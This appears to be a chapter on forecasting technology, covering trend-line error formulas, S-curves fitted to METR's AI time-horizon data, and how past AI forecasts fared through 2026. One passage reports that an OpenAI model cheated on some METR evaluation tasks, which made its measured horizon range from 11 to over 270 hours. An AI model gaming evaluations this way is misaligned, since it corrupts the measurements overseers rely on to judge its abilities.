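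Rosenberg gives another reason to think that much technological change can be forecast. According to business surveys he cites, about 80% of research and development spending goes into improving existing products. These products have a record of past performance, which forecasters need to predict rates of change.

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who also commented on the paper, compared technology to biological evolution. Nobody knows which new variants will appear or fully understands why some survive. Mokyr noted that 70% of the new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within a year, which he took as a sign of how hard prediction is. The fate of any single product is hard to predict, but a supermarket manager who knows the 70% figure can plan for it without knowing which products will fail. The figure therefore also supports the reply to Popper.

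Rosenberg's argument therefore applies most strongly to the economic and social effects of a technology, because these depend on complementary inventions and new uses, and measurements of a device contain no information about either. This may be why Wise found those effects harder to predict than the technology itself.

### Predicting a mind greater than one's own

Popper and Rosenberg had human inventors in mind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that forecasting breaks down when the inventors are much cleverer than the forecasters. He expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In his view, such minds would make progress much faster, partly by creating still more intelligent minds in even less time.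 Vinge called this event the Singularity, a point at which people have to discard their existing models. He thought authors who tried to write realistic stories about future technology had noticed the problem early, when they felt "an opaque wall across the future" getting closer.

Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could exceed ours. "Weak superhumanity" is a humanlike mind that runs much faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind of a different quality, and he admitted that it was hard to say what that would be like. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life.

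Technological change is much easier to predict if AI is superhuman only in the weak sense, meaning that it thinks as people do but faster. A million such researchers would probably make the kinds of discoveries that people would have made anyway, only earlier. The calculation behind "a century of progress in a decade" treats AI as a large addition to ordinary research effort. It is less useful if AIs work on problems, or in ways, that no human researcher would have thought of.

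Even in the strong case, predicting what a stronger player will do is different from predicting that it will win. An amateur who could predict every move of a chess grandmaster could play those moves and be as strong as the grandmaster. Amateurs are not that strong, so they can't predict every move, but they can predict the result with some precision. The standard Elo rating system does this using only the players' ratings, with no information about openings or tactics. A player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's lead in rating points and a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

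Vinge's limit therefore applies to predicting the moves, but some forecasts of outcomes can still be made. These forecasts depend on three conditions that chess meets and the future may not. The first is that the forecaster knows what the stronger player is trying to achieve. The rules of chess settle this, but a forecaster who does not know an AI system's goals learns little from being told that it will reach them.

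There also has to be room for skill to matter. Two careful players of noughts and crosses will always draw, even if one of them is a genius. In the same way, no amount of intelligence lets a signal travel faster than light, and a year-long drug trial still takes a year. Forecasts based on physical limits, or on steps of fixed length, therefore hold up better than most. (Cleverer researchers might find a way to do without the trial, which is why the second kind of forecast is less safe than the first.)

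Finally, the forecaster has to know which game is being played. MacIntyre illustrates this with a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg, which a moderately good player can win as the Confederates, although General Lee lost the real battle. The player knows from the start which units will take part, where the fighting will be and how long it will last, none of which Lee knew. Elo ratings have a similar weakness, because they are calculated from past games, and a new kind of mind would have played none.

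In practice, Vinge treated the approach to the Singularity as predictable and only what came after it as unknown. He based his dates on the steady progress of computer hardware, and he expected machines to take over more and more highly skilled jobs as the Singularity approached. He also described what people would see if he was wrong. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, hardware would stop improving early in the 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and nothing would ever "wake up".

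He also reported a forecast by the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that somebody would more probably than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the twentieth century. Good could define the machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and could reason about what would follow, without knowing how to build it. As with human hibernation, people could describe the machine and predict a date for it, but the date could be wrong, and Good's was too early.

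But in one respect Vinge's claim is a greater threat to forecasting than Popper's. The reply to Popper assumes that discoveries will keep coming from roughly the same process, so that past rates are a guide to future ones. That assumption may fail if machines take over the research. Statisticians call such a change a structural break, where the process behind a trend changes and earlier data become misleading. Vinge does not show that the rate would become unknowable, but a forecaster would need to understand the new process or wait for new data.

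The three arguments rule out a well-founded description of a radically new idea before anyone has had it. They also give good reason to distrust any supposedly complete list of a new invention's uses, and any detailed account of what a much stronger mind will do. They do not rule out estimates of rates and costs, predicted dates for things people can already describe, or forecasts of what will happen if a certain condition holds. Only past data can show how good those estimates can be.

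## How far can a trend line be trusted?

Farmer and Lafond compared nuclear and solar power in a paper that is mainly about forecast errors. They wanted to know how far off a trend line through past costs is likely to be when extended one year, five years or twenty, so they derived a formula for the error and tested it on 53 technologies.

### A random walk with drift

They started from Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. They use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Such a trend is easiest to handle through the natural logarithm of the cost, because a constant percentage fall then becomes a constant subtraction. If y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, the model is

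y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The noise, n(t), is a random shock that averages zero and has standard deviation K. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated μ at −0.10 and K at 0.15. With these values, the price falls by about 10% in a typical year, but a rise of 5% or a fall of 22% would not be unusual.

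In a random walk with drift, a technology's price falls at a steady rate on average, but shocks to it are permanent. Suppose a shortage of some raw material pushes the price 20% above its trend. A forecaster who has fitted a straight line expects the price to drop back to the line. A forecaster using the random walk starts from the current price, so they expect it to fall at the usual rate from there and stay 20% higher than it would have been without the shortage. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

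The forecasting method averages the m most recent yearly changes to estimate the slope, μ, then extends the line from the latest cost. A forecast for τ years ahead can go wrong because of new shocks or a misjudged slope.

Each coming year adds a shock with variance K². The variances of independent shocks add up, so after τ years they come to τK². The slope is uncertain too, because an average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m. If the slope is slightly wrong, the forecast is off by τ times as much after τ years, and multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ². This contributes τ²K²/m. The past shocks that distorted the slope have nothing to do with the future ones, so the two parts simply add:

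variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With five past changes (m = 5), it works out like this:

| Years ahead | Accumulated shocks | Misjudged slope | Total, in units of K² | Typical error if K = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | a factor of 1.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | a factor of 1.37 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | a factor of 1.73 |

Up to five years ahead, most of the error in the forecast comes from new shocks. After that, more of it comes from error in the estimated slope. A longer record reduces the slope error, so using twenty past changes instead of five would cut the total error at ten years from 30 to 15. But no amount of past data could bring it below 10, because the shocks of the next ten years haven't happened yet.

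Polyester fibre, one of the technologies in the data, has a K of about 0.1 and a drift of −0.12. A ten-year forecast would put its cost at 30% of today's. If that forecast were based on only five past changes, the actual cost would fall between 17% and 52% of today's about two times in three. The range is wide, but all of it is well below today's cost.

The table assumes that the forecaster knows K. In practice the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few yearly changes, and five years of changes can vary unusually little by chance. Farmer and Lafond's full formula for errors measured against the estimated K therefore has an extra factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). For m = 5 this factor is 2, so 1.2, 10 and 30 become 2.4, 20 and 60. For the 33 yearly changes in their solar data it is 1.07, which hardly matters.

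### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting past events using only the data available before them. Their data ranged from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and milk, with a large share of industrial chemicals. For each technology, they started from every possible past year and used only the latest six years of costs (five year-to-year changes) to forecast costs in every later year on record. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 made for no more than twenty years ahead.

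The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that a shock tends to be followed by another in the same direction. Such shocks cancel out less, so the cost moves further from its trend. The autocorrelation may arise partly because many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk makes successive changes correlated. To account for it, Farmer and Lafond let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones across nearly the whole range of horizons.

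They chose 0.63 because it matched, so the agreement is less impressive than it sounds. When they instead averaged estimates of θ from the separate technologies, they got 0.25, which their statistical tests rejected. The higher figure may therefore be compensating for other things the model leaves out. Still, adjusting a single number was enough to fit twenty horizons and the overall spread of the errors, even though there might have been no value that fit.

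The model also leaves out structural breaks, although several technologies in the data had them. Farmer and Lafond didn't try to predict the breaks or remove them, so the errors measured in the hindcast include those caused by breaks. They concluded that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Another result supports this: errors kept shrinking as the forecasts used more past changes, from 4 up to 16. If trends changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

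Error bars made this way allow for breaks in the trend of about the usual size and frequency. They are a poor guide when there is a specific reason to expect an unusual break, such as machines taking over research.

The choice of technologies probably makes trend lines look somewhat more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn. A forecaster without the whole record could not have known which ones to drop. Even among the remaining 53, progress at the longer horizons was slightly slower than forecast, though the evidence for a bias appears only beyond eleven years, where there are fewer data.

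Technologies that improve faster also tend to be less predictable. The cost of milk fell about 2% a year, with a K (the size of the year-to-year fluctuations around the trend) of 0.02. Transistor costs fell about 39% a year with a K of 0.24, and DNA sequencing costs fell about 57% a year with a K of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond had no reason to expect this pattern and could only guess at the cause. Whatever the cause, forecasts for fast-improving technologies need wider error bars than forecasts for slow ones.

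For solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, their method forecasts a median price of about $0.15 in 2030. The 95% range runs from about two cents to a little over a dollar, and they gave a roughly 5% probability that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. The forecast is this uncertain even though module prices had fallen fairly steadily for 33 years.

### Cost against time and cost against production

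In 1936 an engineer named Wright proposed that aeroplanes get cheaper as people build more of them. This is more plausible than the idea behind a trend line drawn against the calendar, that progress comes with the passing of time. Wright's law holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. For solar modules, the fall is about 23%.

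*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tests Wright's law with the same kind of hindcast on 51 of the 53 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, even though its forecasts used the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have.

This is because cumulative production is a running total. One bad year for sales barely changes it, so it tends to grow along a smooth exponential even when yearly production fluctuates. If the total doubles at regular intervals, a fixed percentage fall per doubling and a fixed percentage fall per year describe the same line. Cumulative production of solar modules doubled about every 2.2 years, and a 23% fall every 2.2 years is equivalent to 11% a year, the same rate measured directly from the price record. When production grows at a constant rate, the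 error formula for Wright's law becomes K²(τ + τ²/m) again.

The two laws give different forecasts when the growth of production speeds up or slows down. If the growth rate of cumulative solar production halved, Moore's law would still predict a fall in cost of 11% a year, but Wright's law would predict 6%. A government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels needs to know which law is right, and the hindcast can't show that. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that production causes the fall in cost. Lower prices also make people buy more, so falling costs probably cause some of the growth in production.

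Trends in AI have the same hidden condition, which is that training compute keeps growing at its recent pace. A chart of capability against release date only covers a period of such growth, so it can't show what would happen if that growth slowed.

### Where an S-curve bends

The random walk has no ceiling, but every real trend presumably has one. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-curves) is technically true, but complains that it has become an annoying talking point about AI. The claim doesn't specify when a trend will level off.

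Early data rarely supply the date either. Suppose someone measures a growing quantity once a year and gets 1.0, 2.1, 3.8, 8.3 and 15.5. The table shows an exponential and two S-curves, with ceilings of 1,000 and 100, each fitted to those five readings:

| Year | Reading | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
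| 2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 15.4 |
| 6 | – | 62 | 60 | 44 |
| 8 | – | 245 | 201 | 77 |
| 10 | – | 964 | 500 | 93 |
| 12 | – | 3,800 | 798 | 98 |

All three curves stay within 8% of every reading. By year 12 the highest forecast is nearly forty times the lowest.

By year 4, the S-curve with a ceiling of 100 has reached about 15% of that ceiling, so its growth rate has fallen by only about 15%. The other S-curve's growth rate has fallen by less than 2%. The readings are off by around 5%, which is enough to hide the difference. If the last reading had been 14.5 instead of 15.5, the S-curve with a ceiling of 100 would have fitted better than the exponential, and a forecaster who trusts the best fit would have predicted about 93 for year 10 instead of 964.

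Waiting for more data helps rule out only low ceilings. A reading near 60 in year 6 would be strong evidence against a ceiling of 100, but it would not help distinguish a ceiling of 1,000 from no ceiling at all. Later data could do that, but by then somebody could propose a ceiling of 10,000.

An S-curve's ceiling becomes much easier to estimate once the curve is clearly past its inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling and the yearly gains stop growing. In the table, the lower S-curve reaches this point soon after year 6 and the higher one in year 10.

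### An S-curve fitted to AI

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) described AI time horizons as growing exponentially, doubling about every seven months. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They argued that AI had already passed the curve's inflection point, which they placed on 6 June 2025.

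That date implies that the curve will level off at roughly four hours. METR had rated OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes, and GPT-5, released that August, at 137 minutes, so the curve was at roughly two hours in June, and the inflection point is halfway up.

The S-curve fitted the measured horizons more closely than METR's exponential, with a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes compared with 18. There are two reasons to give this little weight. First, the measurements are nowhere near that precise. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. Second, Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons in minutes, while METR fits the logarithms, so the early models hardly affect the S-curve. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of one minute is wrong by a factor of thirty, yet this adds less to the total error than missing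 GPT-5 by two minutes. The fit therefore mostly describes the models from late 2024 onwards, whose horizons happened to rise by similar amounts. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of errors isn't fair, and they present the plateau as a plausible alternative to the exponential, not as a firm forecast.

Later measurements exceeded the ceiling, and one earlier measurement already had. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes in December 2025, two months before the date on the S-curve paper, which doesn't include that model. This result alone would not be decisive, because in March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to about a fifth, and a 20% cut would bring Opus 4.5 back under four hours.

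Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the simple S-curve. METR added it on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its horizon as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66, so even the bottom of the interval is above four hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May. The simple S-curve was wrong almost immediately. The old exponential was also too low, since a seven-month doubling from GPT-5's 137 minutes gives only about four hours for February 2026.

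### The two-part version

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves. One stands for the base model and the other for reasoning, the training that gets a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI introduced this with o1-preview in September 2024. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly as each curve bends, and levels off after the last one. On this view, improvement in base models was slowing when reasoning arrived and kept total capability rising. Their fit puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026.

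This is close to Kurzweil's account of computing hardware, except that he expected a successor every time. Ge and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees one, and in their model progress levels off without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. They leave open whether to expect such a breakthrough, since that can't be determined from the data on past horizons.

The two-part curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then falls below it. So measurements from before July can't show which curve is right, and METR's tasks had stopped giving reliable results by May. As Lee explains, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks.

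The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how uncertain these estimates have become. The model cheated on some tasks, and METR (2026) got a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

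People have filled the gap with extrapolation. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability score to calculate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the newest models. But a conversion like this works only if the old relation between scores and horizons still holds, so it can't show whether horizons have begun to depart from their earlier trend.

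The two-part model's S-curve for base models can also be tested by measuring what models can do without written reasoning. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, so if base models passed theirs in November 2024, this ability should have grown little since. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measured it for a newer OpenAI model ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought, or written reasoning). The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, GPT-6 Astra was probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is loose, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour, because the tasks are different from METR's and nearly too easy for the model. Still, a jump from under 7 minutes to 15 or more in less than a year does not fit a flattening curve.

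That leaves the overall shape of the trend uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four curves to METR's results on individual tasks: an exponential, two that are faster than exponential, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, even when the author included older models going back to 2019. The exponential reaches a horizon of one month in September 2028 and 125 years in July 2032. The fastest curve reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029, while the one that levels off almost never reaches either. Each curve's dates have uncertainty intervals of a year or more, which the author considers too narrow because they are calculated as if the human completion times were exact.

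The final version of the S-curve paper has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. That claim could be true for the opposite reason, that growth is faster than exponential. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

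## Have forecasters expected too much of AI or too little?

Forecasters who can't tell from the data which curve AI is following have to rely partly on judgment. Since 2022, several groups have made forecasts about AI precise enough to score. They have tended to underestimate AI's test scores, greatly underestimate its revenue, and overestimate the public's reaction to it.

### The 2022 tournament

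From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate probability forecasts in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

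Four of the 38 were about how well AI systems would do on tests. MATH consists of competition problems for school students, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups had given to the results that occurred:

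| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results were better than the forecasters expected. Rapid improvement in language models probably explains them all, so they count for less than four separate surprises would.

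The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but this may only be because they were more optimistic about technology in general. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

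Typical individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

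Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress over the following year, and 421 replied. Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents came through social media and the site's newsletter, so they already followed AI closely. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The last column of this table divides the actual change by the change that the median forecaster expected, so 100% would be a perfect forecast:

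| Measure | Start | Forecast | Actual | Actual change as a share of forecast change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
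| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

(The starting scores for the last three benchmarks include OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, which some respondents had not yet seen.)

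The forecasters did well overall on benchmarks, and two of their forecasts were almost exactly right. On Cybench, some of those who explained their forecasts had ignored the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, many expected scores to approach the maximum quickly, as they often do once AI models start to do well on a benchmark. This record is much better than the 2022 tournament's, but the comparison is loose because the 2025 group was more enthusiastic about AI and had to forecast only one year ahead.

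Forecasters most underestimated annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The organisers had given respondents a starting figure that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8. The outdated starting figure and the underestimated growth therefore contributed about equally to the error.

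The survey also covered risk, using the ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. If the three rises were independent, the forecasts implied about a 12% chance of this, so it is weak evidence that the forecasters expected too little. Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much AI could help a person with only basic training to make CBRN weapons. However, the ratings describe what OpenAI believes its models could do, not actual harm.

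Public concern about AI hardly changed, but the measure is narrow because someone can worry about AI and still name the cost of living as the country's top problem.

Longer series of one-year forecasts are rare. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own, made between 2018 and 2025. It rated 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. These totals don't show whether the wrong forecasts overestimated or underestimated AI.

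### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of very fast progress, is a story about how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later, so real progress could fall behind the story without proving their forecasts wrong.

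The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo where most of *AI 2027*'s authors work, has since compared the story's pace with that of real events. In the story, OpenAI's valuation rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. The real rise took until October, six months instead of two, so it happened at a third of the predicted pace. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall quantitative progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace.

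That figure depends on debatable choices. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each category first to keep these from dominating. A plain average of all fifteen gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The grade for METR's time horizons is even less certain, because the graph published with the story contained an error. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a corrected curve, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published one.

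A low grade for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to the people developing it, has a similar problem. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the low grade came mostly from a change of mind about how large uplift had been at the start. Uplift may therefore have grown about as fast as predicted, but from a lower starting point.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. It also dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the world was catching up with the story. One of the dropped predictions, among the least accurate, was that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%.

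The errors again differ by subject. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion in the story. The AI Futures Project said the largest error by August was about the public's attention to AI. The authors had also expected China to merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign of this. They had imagined the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but at the end of 2025 they estimated the lead at two months at most.

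### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, came third in the 2025 survey, but her revenue forecast of $17 billion was little better than the median survey forecast. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she was calling her software forecasts "much too conservative".

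Nobody can score the 24-hour forecast properly, since it lies above the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks. Cotra had given this possibility about a one-in-five chance. Her revenue forecast of $110 billion for the same three companies in December 2026 looks too low. In July, the podcast host Wiblin (2026) calculated in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for over $200 billion. He was extrapolating from a few months of exceptional growth, but even 55% of that figure would match Cotra's median.

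She also chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) has her assessment of all ten from 13 August, made with a lot of help from two AI models:

| Subject | Task with an 80% chance | August | Task with a 20% chance | August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at the card game *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
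| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple story game lasting two hours | Probably done | Make an excellent one lasting ten hours | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

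Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. As a rough check, her probabilities in the table add up to five successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August at an even rate. By then AI had done or probably done three of the tasks, or five if the two unclear ones count, so it was somewhere between on schedule and about 60% ahead. It was far ahead in mathematics. AI systems had proved more than a dozen open questions, and the journal paper is unclear only because they might still be unable to write up the work well enough. AI was nowhere near being able to plan a wedding, which involves weeks of dealing with caterers and photographers.

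Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also underestimated AI's progress in software. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, he extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. The best model reached that in May 2026.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026; "SWE" means software engineering), Greenblatt explained what he had got wrong. He had expected time horizons on work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but the factor now looked closer to twenty. On such work, an AI system can write its own tests, fix whatever fails and repeat this for as long as necessary, so it can recover from most of its mistakes. In Greenblatt's trials, AI completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work on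 large software projects, although the code was poor. When the work wasn't easy to test, the same systems often made bad choices, and he thought their judgment was improving much more slowly. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

Some forecasters expected too much of AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code sometime between June and September 2025. Greenblatt judged that autumn that this had not happened. According to Wiblin, Anthropic still put the share of its own code written by AI at 80% in mid-2026. Anthropic also told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt gave that about a 6% chance.

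### Impressive or useful?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a well-known summary of this record. In his view, AI models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. ("Timelines" are the dates by which people expect some very advanced form of AI.)

The results mostly support his view of how impressive AI would be. Respondents to the 2025 survey generally expected advanced AI soon, and their benchmark forecasts were about right. By the summer of 2026, AI had done better in mathematics than Cotra expected, even though she had already thought very rapid progress was possible that year.

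Usefulness is harder to judge. Even the enthusiasts in the survey expected only about half the actual revenue, so if customers pay for AI because it helps them, it became useful faster than either camp predicted. Selling below cost can't explain the growth. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. The rent for a 2022 AI chip also rose by half after December 2025, although such chips normally get cheaper with age. Still, some customers may be paying for experiments that won't work out.

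Other evidence supports Patel. Naam points to OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* had predicted, and also more slowly than METR's trend implied. Greenblatt had estimated in April that time horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

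These findings are compatible, because a tool can be worth paying for long before it can do a whole job. A programmer will pay for AI today to do the parts of a project that are easy to check, even if it can't be trusted with the rest. Patel's remark is right about AI replacing workers, but the revenue figures contradict it when applied to AI that helps them.

### The swing in AGI dates

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive attract the most attention. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. During 2025 many experts moved their dates later. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin had just finished a video explaining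 why experts' dates were moving later, and he calls it perhaps the worst-timed thing he has published.

The change of mood in 2025 seems to have been forecasters' reaction to disappointment with GPT-5 and to a series of interviews about what AI still lacked. It had little to do with measured progress. According to Wiblin, GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend, although many people took it as proof that AI had stalled.

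In 2026 the dates moved earlier. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029 at the start of the year, mid-2028 by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and November 2027 in August. That month, his colleague Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. With a range that wide, moving the median by two or three years is a fairly small change of opinion.

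In August the group also reported being somewhat more confident, because three methods had given Kokotajlo similar dates. But Kokotajlo had supplied the estimates that went into all three, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Less than three months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Even under the group's most aggressive model, an AI-driven speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all moved their forecasts for an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027.

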